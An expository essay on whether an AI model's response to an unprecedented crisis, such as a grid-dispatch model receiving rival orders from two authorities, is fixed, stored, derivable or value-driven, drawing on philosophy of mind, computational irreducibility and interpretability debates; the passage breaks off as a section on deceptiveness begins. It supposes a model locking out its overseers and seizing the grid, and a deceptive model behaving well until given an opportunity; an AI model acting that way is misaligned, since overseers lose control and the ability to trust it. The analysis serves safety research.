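# Whether an AI model's response to an unprecedented situation is encoded in advance or computed on encounter

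## What it can mean for a response to be encoded in advance

Developers train an AI model on a large but finite set of examples, and people then use it in situations those examples did not cover. Usually these situations differ only slightly from the examples. But a war, a coup or a dispute between the institutions that instruct the model could present it with a choice that differs in important ways from everything in training and testing. In such an unprecedented situation, the model may continue to serve the people it works for, or it may defect, meaning that it stops serving them and acts against their interests.

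It would be useful to know beforehand how a model will respond to an unprecedented situation. Researchers disagree about whether the response already exists inside the model, where good enough tools could find it, or whether the model computes it only when it processes the situation. Part of this disagreement is about what "encoded in advance" means. The phrase has at least four senses, and in one of them every trained model's response is encoded in advance.

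### A grid under two authorities

Suppose a model manages a region's electricity under orders from the national energy ministry. Every few minutes it decides which power stations run and, when supply falls short, which districts lose power. One night a court annuls the ministry's mandate, another court suspends that ruling, and a provincial council announces that it now holds lawful authority over the grid. The model receives two properly signed orders, one from the ministry to send power to the capital and one from the council to keep it in the province, and there is not enough for both.

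The model could obey the ministry or obey the council. It could keep to the last schedule that nobody disputed and ask for human help. It could also lock both bodies out and run the grid on its own judgment, which would be a defection. Its training covered shortages, forged orders and a good deal of constitutional law, but never two apparently lawful masters at once. (If neighbouring grids run similar models, one refusal may set off others, which is what threshold models of mass defection describe. One grid is enough for now.)

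The model here is a language model, a neural network that turns text into more text. Training sets its *weights*, often many billions of numbers, which stay the same while the model is in use. The *context* is everything the model has received or written so far in the current task. In this example, it includes the standing instructions, the grid readings and the two orders. The network combines the context with the weights in a long series of simple arithmetic steps, which produce temporary numbers called *activations*. Some patterns in the activations correspond to concepts. Researchers call these patterns *features*, and a feature is often a direction in the space of possible activations. A feature for official authority might be strong while the model processes the ministry's signature and absent while it processes a weather report.

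The calculation produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the context, and runs the calculation again. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. This reasoning becomes part of the context too, so each sentence of it changes the input used to produce the next.

In symbols, let W stand for the weights, x for the context and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the words of the response. Then

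P(response | x, W) = p(y₁ | x, W) × p(y₂ | x, y₁, W) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, W).

Every factor on the right has a definite value for any context whatever, including a context that nobody has ever written.

### Four senses of "encoded"

The formula already implies the weakest of the four senses. A response is *fixed* in this sense if the weights determine it, or its probability, for every possible input. The dispatch model's response to the rival orders is fixed on the day its training ends, perhaps years before the courts disagree. If the software always picks the most probable word, the weights determine a single response. In *Before the Choice*, a framework for studying how language models represent possible futures, Sion (2026) makes the related point that the complete input to a deterministic model constrains all the activations that follow. The activations therefore hold no new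 information, but researchers can study how the model organises and uses the information it already has.

Being fixed in advance is a weak condition, which even a thermostat's responses meet. A language model cannot store a separate entry for each context, although the word "encoded" suggests that it does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. A model with a trillion weights has only 10^12 numbers, too few to hold entries for any noticeable share of those contexts. Nearly all its responses must come from general machinery applied to the case at hand, so saying that a response is "in the weights" may mean only that the weights contain the machinery that produces it.

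A response is *stored* if the weights hold a specific feature or rule for this kind of case, such as the rule that a national body outranks a provincial one, and somebody could locate it. Features are patterns of activation that exist only while the model runs, so the weights hold a feature only in the sense that they can produce it when suitable input arrives. An investigator would therefore feed the model test cases, such as a quarrel between two managers over one warehouse, and examine the activations. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to read one property from the activations.

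Such searches can mislead whether they fail or succeed. In a small symbolic world, Sion tried to decode from a model's activations, before it answered, how a path it did not choose would have continued. The probe got 2 per cent of 293 paired cases right, while a baseline with access only to the text and the observed choice got 19.5 per cent. A later, better controlled version reached 52.1 per cent, where guessing gives 50, and chance could easily account for the difference. Sion does not conclude that the model lacked the information, since the probe may have missed it. Even if the probe had succeeded, it could have been picking up information that the model never uses in choosing.

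A response is *derivable* if someone can work it out from the weights with less work than running the model on the case. The derivation need not yield the exact wording, since for most purposes it would be enough to know whom the model will obey. The comparison depends on whether the work of running the model includes producing the input. One run takes perhaps a few minutes of computing. The input is much harder to produce, because nobody yet has the orders, readings and messages of a future crisis, and some of those messages will be replies to what the model itself does. A useful derivation would cover a whole class of crises without anyone having to write each of them out. Whether one exists depends in part on how far trained networks show computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can find the outcome of a process with much less work than running it.

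Finally, a response is *value-driven* if it follows from general values that researchers can measure in advance. For example, they could give the dispatch model several hundred ordinary choices, such as between a hospital and a smelter or between a direct order and a safety margin, and use its answers to estimate a ranking of what it favours. Its response on the night of the rival orders was encoded in advance in this sense if it agrees with that ranking, and if its responses in other versions of that night would have agreed too.

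### How the senses come apart

In one version of the night, the response is fixed and nothing more. The model writes forty pages of reasoning. On page three it notes that the ministry's order cites a statute by its old number. On page eleven it takes this as a sign that the order was drafted before the latest ruling. By page thirty it is using that suspicion as a premise, and on page forty it gives the power to the council. If the order had cited the new number, the model would have given the power to the ministry.

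The response was encoded in advance in the sense that the weights fixed every probability along the way, so the model will write the same forty pages if it is given the same context and the same random draws. But the weights contain no feature or rule for rival authorities that an investigator could find. No short calculation gives the answer either, because every page depends on the wording of the pages before it, and an analyst who did not know about the citation would have had no reason to consider it. The model's measured values also don't predict the response. The model ranks obedience to lawful authority first and the protection of life second, but both bodies claim to be lawful and each order leaves a hospital without power.

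| Sense | What it requires of the dispatch model | On the night of the forty pages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The weights give every possible response a definite probability | Holds |
| Stored | The weights hold a feature or rule for rival authorities that an investigator could locate | Fails: there is no such rule |
| Derivable | Someone can work out whom the model will obey with less work than running it | Fails: the answer hangs on a clerk's citation |
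| Value-driven | The choice follows from a ranking that researchers can measure today | Fails: the ranking favours neither body |

This version is invented, and how often real models behave like it is an empirical question. In other versions, different senses of "encoded in advance" apply. Suppose the model sides with whichever order arrived last. Anyone who has noticed the habit can then predict the outcome from two timestamps, so the response is derivable, though it expresses no value and the network may contain no rule about authorities. Or suppose the model reliably favours whichever order leads to the fewest deaths. Its response is then value-driven, but predicting it requires estimating the deaths under each order, which could take as much work as the model itself does.

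Everyone in the dispute can accept that the response is fixed. They disagree about whether it is stored, derivable or value-driven. Someone who argues that we could find out the response beforehand because the weights determine everything has switched the meaning of "encoded" from fixed to derivable. The opposite mistake is to argue that nobody could have known the response because nobody put a rule for the situation into the model. Philosophers encountered this second mistake in arguments about computer programs long before language models existed.

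### Dennett's chess program

In the 1970s the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking takes place in an inner code, a language of thought. On this theory, believing that snow is white means having a sentence with that content stored in one's head in that code. Dennett (1978) replied in "A Cure for the Common Code?", reprinted in *Brainstorms*. One of his counterexamples is that we all believe wild zebras do not wear overcoats, and believed it for years before anyone mentioned it. It is hard to believe that each of us had already formed that sentence and stored it.

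His better-known counterexample is a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "get the queen out early". The habit emerged from the operation of parts that represented other things.

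In the terms above, the early queen was derivable without being stored. Dennett also gives an account of what it is for a response to be fixed. He writes that a program is a very complicated specification of a "multi-track disposition", a disposition to become disposed, under some conditions, to become disposed under further conditions, and so on until there is an output. Two programs written quite differently can specify the same disposition. He imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, whose programs are equivalent in this way but whose internal processes differ, and holds that whatever Ruth believes, Sally believes too. In the grid case, two models might respond identically to every possible order even though only one contained a rule that an investigator could point to.

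*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) takes up Dennett's case and works out several ways a program can have a habit that no part of the program is about. In the simplest, which Cummins finds boring, the program has a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece whenever a certain circumstance arises. That circumstance tends to arise early, when the highest-rated piece is the queen, so the goal of moving the queen appears during play although nobody wrote it down. This possibility is important for the dispatch model, whose weights might hold a rule to defer to whoever controls the power stations. The goal of obeying the council would then exist for the first time on the night itself. An earlier search for that goal would have found nothing, but an investigator who found the general rule would have learned nearly everything about how the model would respond.

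The habit may instead come from the order in which the program evaluates moves. Cummins imagines a program that evaluates moves by its lesser pieces first and queen moves only if none of those scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to make in the opening, the lesser pieces' moves will score too low and the program will turn to its queen too early in game after game.

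The habit may even lie partly outside the program. Perhaps the program's poor tactics for controlling the centre lead good opponents to play so that the queen is its only defence. Cummins compares this with directions to his house that consist of left turns, right turns and houses to count. The directions lead to a particular house only in combination with the streets, so someone who also had such directions to Paul's house could not tell whether the two men live in the same place without following both sets on the ground or on a detailed map.

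A dispatch model could side with the council in this way. Suppose it acts on the most recent valid order, and the council's staff happen to reissue theirs every ten minutes while the ministry sends its order only once. The council would get its electricity even though the weights encode no preference for councils, and the outcome would reverse if the ministry reissued its order more often than the council did. Someone who inspected the model with great skill but knew nothing about the two offices' habits would not predict the outcome.

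So the absence of a stored rule is no evidence that a response is unpredictable. But the dispatch model's response may be harder to predict than the queen's moves, and the comparison with a trained network is loose here. The rival designer described a habit that opponents can see repeatedly in ordinary games. The night of the rival orders happens only once, so any prediction about it has to rest on other kinds of cases and on a belief that the model will treat that night the same way.

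Saying that a rule is absent also means something different for a chess program than for a language model. People wrote the chess program, so a person can read through it and report that no line mentions early queens. No one wrote a language model's weights line by line, and there is no agreed list of the features they can produce. Cummins distinguishes rules that a system merely executes, as a rubber band "executes" the rule to stretch when pulled, from rules that it represents to itself and can use as premises or revise. The rules in a language model's weights seem to be merely executed. But once the model has written "the later order prevails" in its chain of thought, it can use that rule as a premise or correct it, so the same rule can go from being executed to being represented.

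### Beliefs one has and beliefs one would form

Dennett's example is about whether anything in a system corresponds to a habit. Robert Audi's 1994 essay "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe", reprinted in his collection *Rational Belief* (2015), draws a distinction that bears more directly on timing. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds without having it in mind. The review of *Rational Belief* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of believing that one's computer has a qwerty keyboard. Someone who has only a disposition to believe something does not yet believe it, but would in the right circumstances. For example, most people have never held beliefs about most of the endlessly many truths about how one number relates to another, but would form the right belief if they considered the question. Audi explains the difference partly in terms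 of access, since a person can retrieve a dispositional belief from memory but still has to form a belief they are only disposed to hold.

He also distinguishes a disposition to believe something from a mere capacity to come to believe it. With a disposition, the causal basis is already in place, and the person need only think of the proposition to believe it. This gives three possibilities in the grid example. The dispatch model may have learned from a manual that the last agreed schedule stands in a dispute, and retrieve that rule. It may have learned no such rule, but be constituted so that it would reach the same conclusion as soon as it considered the two orders. Or it may merely be capable of reaching that conclusion, along with several others, depending on what else happens that night. All three models have a "disposition" in the loose sense that there is a fact about what each would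 do if the situation arose, but only the first has a stored answer to retrieve. The second is perhaps the most interesting, because all the grounds of its answer are already present and can be studied, even though the answer itself isn't stored.

In *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition*, Byerly (2012) borrows two terms from Audi's essay that help specify what such a study would have to establish. The realization conditions of a disposition are the circumstances that trigger it, and its constitutive manifestations are what then happens. For a fragile glass, these are a certain pressure and shattering. For the dispatch model, an investigator would need to identify both which features of a disputed order trigger the response and what the response is. A finding that the model "tends to stay neutral in disputes" identifies the manifestation but leaves the conditions vague, so it doesn't establish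 whether an unprecedented situation would trigger the response.

*Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (Frise, 2018) discusses a case from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman that helps show how much of a response can exist before the relevant information arrives. A passenger wakes from a nap on a train and has not yet opened his eyes. He would acquire many beliefs about the landscape just by opening them, but it would be odd to say that he already has those beliefs. Frise notes that philosophers who define belief by dispositions exclude such cases by leaving out dispositions that depend on new information from the senses. The dispatch model on the night of the forty pages is in the passenger's position. Its weights fix how it would respond to each possible set of orders, but the deciding fact, an outdated citation, is not yet in its context window.

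Audi's distinction between retrieving and forming is not entirely sharp even for people. Frise reviews the psychology of memory and reports that memory alters information when storing, consolidating and recalling it, so a leading question can change what a witness remembers. He concludes that memory is "more like a factory" than a storehouse. A language model is even less like a storehouse, because it uses the same weights for memory and reasoning and computes every answer afresh, even the capital of France. On a strict reading, then, a model forms all its answers rather than retrieving them. The distinction still holds as a matter of degree, which depends on how much intermediate work lies between the question and the answer and how easily that work could have gone differently. We can't determine the degree from behaviour alone. Sion points out that an agent that turns left at a junction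 may have weighed both paths, repeated a familiar response or followed some local rule, and all three look the same from outside.

Audi's distinction is also about belief, but the dispatch model has to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a standard objection to defining beliefs by the behaviour they produce: someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Similarly, two dispatch models could both retrieve the conclusion that the council is the lawful authority, and only one might hand over the grid.

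## The argument that only running the system reveals what it will do

Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position relative to the sun millions of years from now without calculating it for every day in between. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most systems with complex behaviour allow no such shortcut. He called this computational irreducibility, and several writers on AI safety have argued that advanced AI systems will have it. If they are right, nobody could derive the dispatch model's response to the rival orders from its weights, and someone would have to run the model through that night to find out.

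### Two rules for colouring cells

Wolfram's favourite examples are elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells, each black or white, and a rule that produces the next row. A cell's new colour depends only on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. In the simplest experiment, the first row has one black cell and the rest are white.

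Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Filling in the rows one by one takes roughly n² updates to reach row n, or about a million for row 1,000. But the pattern turns out to be Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black, so there is a formula for every cell. The cell x places to the right of the centre in row t is black exactly when

C(t, k) is odd, with k = (t + x)/2,

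where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from t. (If t + x is odd, the cell is white.) A theorem by the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas makes this easy to check: C(t, k) is odd exactly when every power of two in the binary form of k also occurs in that of t. Row 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. For the cell 40 places to the right, k is 520, or 512 + 8. Both numbers occur in the row's sum, so the cell is black. Two places further on, k is 521, which needs a 1 that the row's sum lacks, so that cell is white. The whole calculation fits on the back of an envelope.

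Rule 30 looks no more complicated. A cell takes the old colour of its left neighbour, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. With 1 for black, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and then appears to continue at random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 in all for answers to three questions about this column. One is whether anybody can find its nth cell with less than about n units of work, when the direct method takes about n². Another is whether the column ever starts to repeat. It does not in the first billion steps, but this does not rule out repetition later.

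The question about repetition was still open in September 2026. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out the simplest kind of repetition, in which a column settles permanently on one colour, but leaves all longer periods open. It also compares Rule 30 with Rule 90 when the first row has two black cells with one white cell between them. Under Rule 90, one can tell without running the system that the middle cell stays white for ever, because the pattern is symmetric and the cell's two neighbours always cancel. Under Rule 30, the symmetry breaks and the middle cell does not stay white. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (Nersissian, 2026) proves bounds on the periods of diagonals in an arithmetic version of Rule 30 and leaves further questions about periods open.

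Nobody had found a shortcut for Rule 30 when Wolfram set the prizes, but that doesn't prove none exists. Wolfram himself points out that until the 1990s mathematicians assumed nobody could compute the nth digit of π without computing all the digits before it. Simon Plouffe found a way to do it in 1995.

### What a proof of irreducibility would have to show

Wolfram's definition is hard to make exact. Taken literally, it requires every method of finding the nth state to pass through all the earlier states. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that this is too strict, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of each state in turn and undo the alteration at the end. Such a program would never compute the original earlier states, but it would not be a shortcut.

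Their definition therefore allows for programs that compute the earlier states in disguised form. An automaton is irreducible if every program that can compute its nth state, for all n, must produce along the way some data from which a second program can quickly recover each earlier state. "Quickly" means in much less time than the automaton itself needs, on average, for one step. It follows that no program can beat the most efficient step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor. They prove this by attaching the second program to any supposedly faster program, so that it writes out every intermediate state as it goes. This adds almost no running time, and the result is a full simulation, which can't be faster than the most efficient one.

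Zwirn and Delahaye could not show that any particular system meets the definition of computational irreducibility. They list Rule 30 and the function that gives the nth prime number as candidates, and describe proving a case as an open problem. Anyone who calls a neural network computationally irreducible is therefore claiming a property that the best-known formal treatment did not establish even for Rule 30, which can be written in one line.

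Two features of the definition limit what it could imply about an AI model. First, it ignores constant factors, so a model could be irreducible even if a predictor always needed only a thousandth as much computation. Second, it concerns methods that work for every n. For any single case, there is a very fast program that just prints the answer. For the night of the rival orders, that program prints "The model obeys the council." The difficulty is knowing that this answer is right, and irreducibility is a claim about general methods for knowing this.

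### Park's argument from ecology

*The limited upside of interpretability* (Park, 2022) applies computational irreducibility to AI safety in a critique of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations how it produces its outputs. Park takes living systems as the best available guide to very large networks because training, like evolution, is a simple process that builds intricate structure nobody designed. Ecologists have had little success predicting how an ecosystem will respond to an invasive species or a changed climate. Park follows Beckage and colleagues in attributing this to computational irreducibility, which they trace to three causes. Nobody can list beforehand which features of the surroundings will matter to a species, the members of a community interact in very complex ways, and organisms can create new niches.

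Park expects the same causes to operate in both an advanced AI agent and its environment. An analyst would then have to predict how the two behave together. On the night of the rival orders, the dispatch model's first message might prompt the ministry to threaten a shutdown, and the threat would enter the context and change what the model does next. Even an analyst who understood the weights perfectly would still need to predict the ministry's response.

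Park goes further, arguing that even if somebody could specify the whole environment in advance, the most efficient way to predict the agent's behaviour would be to run it in that exact environment, and its internal data would offer no shortcut. He concludes that detailed interpretability is unlikely to produce a reliable safety plan in the time available. As a warning, he cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate a brain from the bottom up, and blames its failure on irreducibility.

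In a concession that became the focus of much later discussion, Park accepts that coarse-grained predictions, which give a broad property of the outcome without its details, can hold even in unfamiliar conditions if they rest on sound principles. For example, a gas contains too many molecules to follow, yet a simple law relates its temperature to its pressure. An ecologist may be unable to say which tree will fill a gap in a forest and still predict the forest's overall mix of species fairly well. Park expects such predictions to be narrow in scope. His example of a precise one is Fisher's principle that most sexually reproducing species have equal numbers of male and female offspring, and he stresses that such successes are rare. For AI, he recommends simple measures based on coarse models, such as limiting the actions available to the system.

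The analogy gives some reason to expect that predicting AI agents will be hard, but it doesn't support the stronger claim. Ecologists can measure only a small part of a forest and have no copy to experiment on, whereas researchers can read every weight and activation of a network exactly, change any of them, and repeat the experiment on an identical copy as often as they like. A commenter called Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, made a similar point about brains, and also thought that bad management and inflated goals could explain the Human Brain Project's failure. Park had already considered better access to data in his essay, and expected it to speed the work up moderately without removing irreducibility. That is reasonable if large networks are irreducible, but whether they are is the question in dispute.

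### The argument from deliberation

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Pessimism about AI Safety*, reach a similar conclusion without appealing to biology. They define the prediction problem as the task of foreseeing whether an AI system's actions will lead to acceptable outcomes, and regard it as more basic than the problem of giving the system good values. Their main argument starts from the premise that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation, the weighing of reasons before a decision, will end before going through it. If a fairly simple algorithm could predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system will act safely, the system could run that algorithm on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. This would contradict the premise, so they conclude that no such algorithm exists.

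The argument applies only to predictions made "with certainty". People often predict their own decisions with fair confidence, and one example the paper gives is knowing, without much thought, that one will not have ice cream for dinner. Its authors accept that the argument does not cover predictions that come with probabilities. They still doubt that such predictions will be good enough, because the stakes are high and nobody has a method with a provable margin of error. They also cite the good regulator theorem, according to which anything that controls a system must contain a model of it, and worry that a predictor as complex as the AI could be as dangerous as the AI.

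Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a second argument, from computability theory, by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021). In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. An AI could run an arbitrary program and start harming people if that program stops. An algorithm that could judge the safety of every possible AI would therefore have to solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the same reasoning shows no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. They still think the argument puts the burden of proof on developers, because a highly capable AI, unlike a calculator, could presumably run arbitrary programs in the course of its work.

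In the shorter restatement, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn kept the argument from computability and left out the one from deliberation, which he described as based on intuition and inessential to the main point. A later essay, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, argues for the same conclusion on the ground that a more intelligent agent has a better model of the world, so a less intelligent agent cannot predict what the more intelligent one will do. This would follow if predicting an agent meant reproducing everything it knows, but it doesn't follow for broader predictions. A chess player can predict losing to a stronger program without being able to predict its moves.

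### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The best-known reply to Park also used chess. In a comment on Park's essay, the AI researcher Erik Jenner agreed that nobody will predict an advanced AI's actions in detail without running it. But he noted that people can predict that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, will win at chess, even though they can't predict its moves without running it. Someone who inspected an unfamiliar program and found that it searched through possible moves and gave high scores to winning positions could guess that it played well before seeing it play. It might likewise be possible to predict whether an AI will turn on people without predicting its exact actions. Jenner also doubted that running the system could replace inspection. A deceptive model might behave well until it had a real opportunity to do otherwise, so an experimenter would have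 to either fool it into acting as if it had that opportunity or actually provide one.

The analogy is weaker for the dispatch model than for AlphaZero. Chess has fixed rules and a known winning condition, so the prediction that AlphaZero will win can use its goal as a premise. With the dispatch model, the goal is much of what an investigator wants to find out. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection to a similar example, the Go program AlphaGo. If a system's goals are just a summary of how it behaves, knowing them already requires predicting its behaviour. If they are something it learned in training, investigators need a way to tell what it learned. For example, a robot that learned to find the red square in a maze may have learned to like red, and might start painting the floor red if it had paint.

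Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that Park's argument would seem to make people unpredictable too, yet one can predict a good deal about a person from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park completely agreed, and said his main point was that it is hard to identify someone's intentions from access to their brain alone. This is a considerably weaker claim than his original one. If goals allow broad predictions, then irreducibility does not prevent them, and the remaining dispute is whether researchers can learn a model's goals from its internals, its behaviour, or neither.

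Park also wrote that a simplified model of a system should rest on principles "likely to be valid" in the new environment, but he faulted predictions from internal data because their assumptions would not be "guaranteed to be valid" there. Another commenter noticed this switch from likelihood to guarantee, and argued that hardly anyone expects guarantees and that no science outside fundamental physics provides them. Coarse models transfer poorly to new conditions in ecology but fairly well in chemistry. Networks are complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are easy to repeat, as in chemistry, so it is hard to say in advance how well coarse models of them will transfer. The commenter also disliked the term "computational irreducibility" because it turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no property.

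### When a coarse view is predictable

Cellular automata allow a cleaner test of whether a system can be unpredictable in detail and predictable in outline. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, published in 2004, tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and looked for a way to replace each block with a single symbol so that the symbols followed a rule of their own. If A is the original rule, B the coarse one and P the replacement, then for every starting row x they required

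P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x)).

Running the detailed system for N steps and then blurring the result must give the same thing as blurring first and then running the coarse system for one step. So two starting rows that look alike when blurred must stay alike when blurred, however much they differ in detail.

Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided it into blocks of three cells and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. This happens because, under Rule 146, a solid run of black loses one cell at each end at every step, and a run of three black cells arises only from a longer run. We can therefore predict when a large solid patch will disappear, but the speckle around it remains as hard to predict as before.

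Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. One was Rule 110, which they count as irreducible because it can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row. Zwirn and Delahaye list it only as a candidate for irreducibility. Its simplest coarse version is Rule 0, under which everything turns white at once. This works because Rule 110 never generates the sequence 01010, so an observer who looks only for that sequence will not find it after the first row. The prediction is always right but gives almost no information, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial.

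Rule 30 was one of the 16 rules for which no coarse-graining had been found. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) later searched exhaustively for elementary coarse versions with blocks of up to seven cells, where the earlier exhaustive search had stopped at four. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for those 16 rules. Nobody has proved that none exists for larger blocks.

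These results support Jenner against the strong form of Park's claim, since a system can be unpredictable in detail but predictable in some respects. They also give some support to Park's warning about scope, because an investigator can't choose a question and expect the system to have a coarse rule that answers it. Rule 146 has one for large solid patches, and Rule 110 has one for a sequence that never appears. For the dispatch model, the coarse property we want to predict is whether it keeps serving the people it works for. The model would be predictable in the way Rule 146 is only if it reached the same verdict in any two crises that share a short list of relevant features. It did not do so on the night of the forty pages, when a statute number was enough to change whom it obeyed.

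### What running a transformer costs

The dispatch model is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and some of the questions about it have definite answers. The easiest case is when the investigator already has the complete context. The model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight plus some work that grows with the length of the context. A model with a trillion weights would need about 5 × 10^16 operations to write forty pages, or about 25,000 tokens. A modern AI chip that performs 10^15 operations a second could in principle do this in under a minute, although it would take longer in practice.

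Predicting a model's response to a known context is therefore never harder than running the model. If software picks the tokens at random, repeated runs will show how often each response occurs. This weakens much of the argument from irreducibility. A process is irreducible if nobody can get its result with less computation than carrying it out. For a forest, that means waiting to see what happens, but an investigator who has a model's weights can do all the work a year early on a copy that controls nothing. Even if the response is not stored anywhere and the model has to compute it, the investigator can have the copy compute it before the crisis.

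A single pass is also a rather limited computation. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the context can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass, provided the transformer stores its numbers with realistic precision. Such a circuit can do many operations in parallel but few in sequence. Running Rule 30 for n rows, at least by the direct method, takes n steps in sequence, because each row depends on the one before it. A model that has to answer immediately therefore can't run the long chain of dependent steps that makes irreducibility plausible.

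Transformers can carry out longer computations by writing out their reasoning. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that a transformer that writes t intermediate tokens can simulate any t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If t can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in time that grows the same way. Suppose the dispatch model's standing instructions told it to settle ties by working out the colour of the 500th cell in Rule 30's centre column and choosing the council if the cell was black. If the model followed them correctly, predicting its decision would be as hard to shortcut as Rule 30. An investigator could look up the cell in Wolfram's published list, but only because somebody had already run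 the rule.

The theorem is about what a transformer with suitable weights could do, and it does not show that trained models reason through a crisis in such a convoluted way. A long chain of thought may mostly justify a conclusion the model reached near the start. But while the shallow depth of the computation limits how intricate the path to an answer can be when a model answers at once, no comparable limit applies when it writes a long chain of thought first.

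### Asking about every context

Often an investigator instead wants to know whether there is any context in which the model would defect. If f(W, x) is the response of a model with weights W to the context x, the question is whether some x in a large set X makes f(W, x) a defection. Testing one x takes little compute, but X contains far too many to test one by one, so any practical method must rule out enormous numbers of them together.

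*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem for much simpler networks made of ReLU units, which pass a number on if it is positive (the unit is "on") and otherwise output zero (the unit is "off"). The task is to decide whether any input within given limits produces an output that breaks a given condition. The paper proved that this is NP-complete, which means that a violation is easy to check once someone has found it, but no known method finds one quickly in all cases. For any one combination of on and off units, the network is a linear formula and the question is easy to answer, but a network of 300 units has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations.

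Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified useful properties of networks of that size, which advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Their method delays deciding whether a unit is on or off until necessary, which lets it skip most of the combinations. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be far easier to verify. But those networks took only five numbers as input, and engineers could define a correct output in one line. A language model with a trillion weights is tens of millions of times as large, and nobody has a formula for identifying which of its possible responses to a constitutional dispute are defections.

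The theoretical limits are even stricter if the model can use unlimited outside memory and run without a time limit. Under Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the result of Alfonseca and colleagues follows directly from this theorem. The calculator reply applies here too, since the theorem concerns all possible programs and a developer needs to understand only the one in use. Real systems also have finite memory and deadlines. A dispatch model that has to decide within ten minutes can be in only finitely many situations, so an algorithm could in principle answer the question about it, though the search would take billions of years.

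### What stands in the way for an unknown crisis

None of these results quite describes the position of someone who wants to know, a year ahead, what the dispatch model will do on the night of the rival orders. The cost of computing its response is not the obstacle, since a run is cheap. The obstacle is the missing input, and a faster way of computing f(W, x) is no help to someone who doesn't have x. Park came close to this in his replies to the comments, where he called complete knowledge of the deployment environment the missing piece. It counts against his own preferred method as much as against interpretability, because nobody can run the model in an exact environment that has yet to come about. (People can invent crises and run the model on those, which raises the separate problem of whether the inventions are close enough.)

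The missing input is harder to supply because the model deals with people. An investigator can copy the model but not the ministry, the council or the courts, and each of them will react to what the model does. If the exchange lasts for hours, a small difference in an early message may lead to a large difference later. Irreducibility in something like Wolfram's sense may well apply here, but it would then be a property of the whole interaction, much of which lies outside the model's weights.

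Whether any context at all would make the model defect matters most when someone can choose the context. If the council's staff are trying to capture the grid and can experiment with wordings, they will look for one that works. If nobody has engineered the crisis, the operator needs to know how often the model would defect in crises that could occur, and a single bizarre text that sets it off may not matter much. Estimating that rate is far easier than ruling out every exception. If 3,000 crises drawn at random from the right population produced no defection, one could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, but no one can draw a random sample of unprecedented crises.

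A coarse rule that ties the model's loyalty to a few features of a crisis, whatever else the crisis contains, could make up for the missing input. Computational irreducibility does not exclude such a rule, as Rule 146 shows. Many cellular automata have coarse versions, but this does not guarantee that a model has one, since none has been found so far for Rule 30. Whether a trained model has such a rule depends on what it learned in training and on how it reasons when two of its instructions conflict.

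## The argument that defection arises from ordinary problem-solving

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023), argued that an investigator who searched a model's weights a year ahead for whatever would produce a defection may have nothing to find. This would be so even if predicting the model's behaviour took little compute, so that computational irreducibility was no obstacle.

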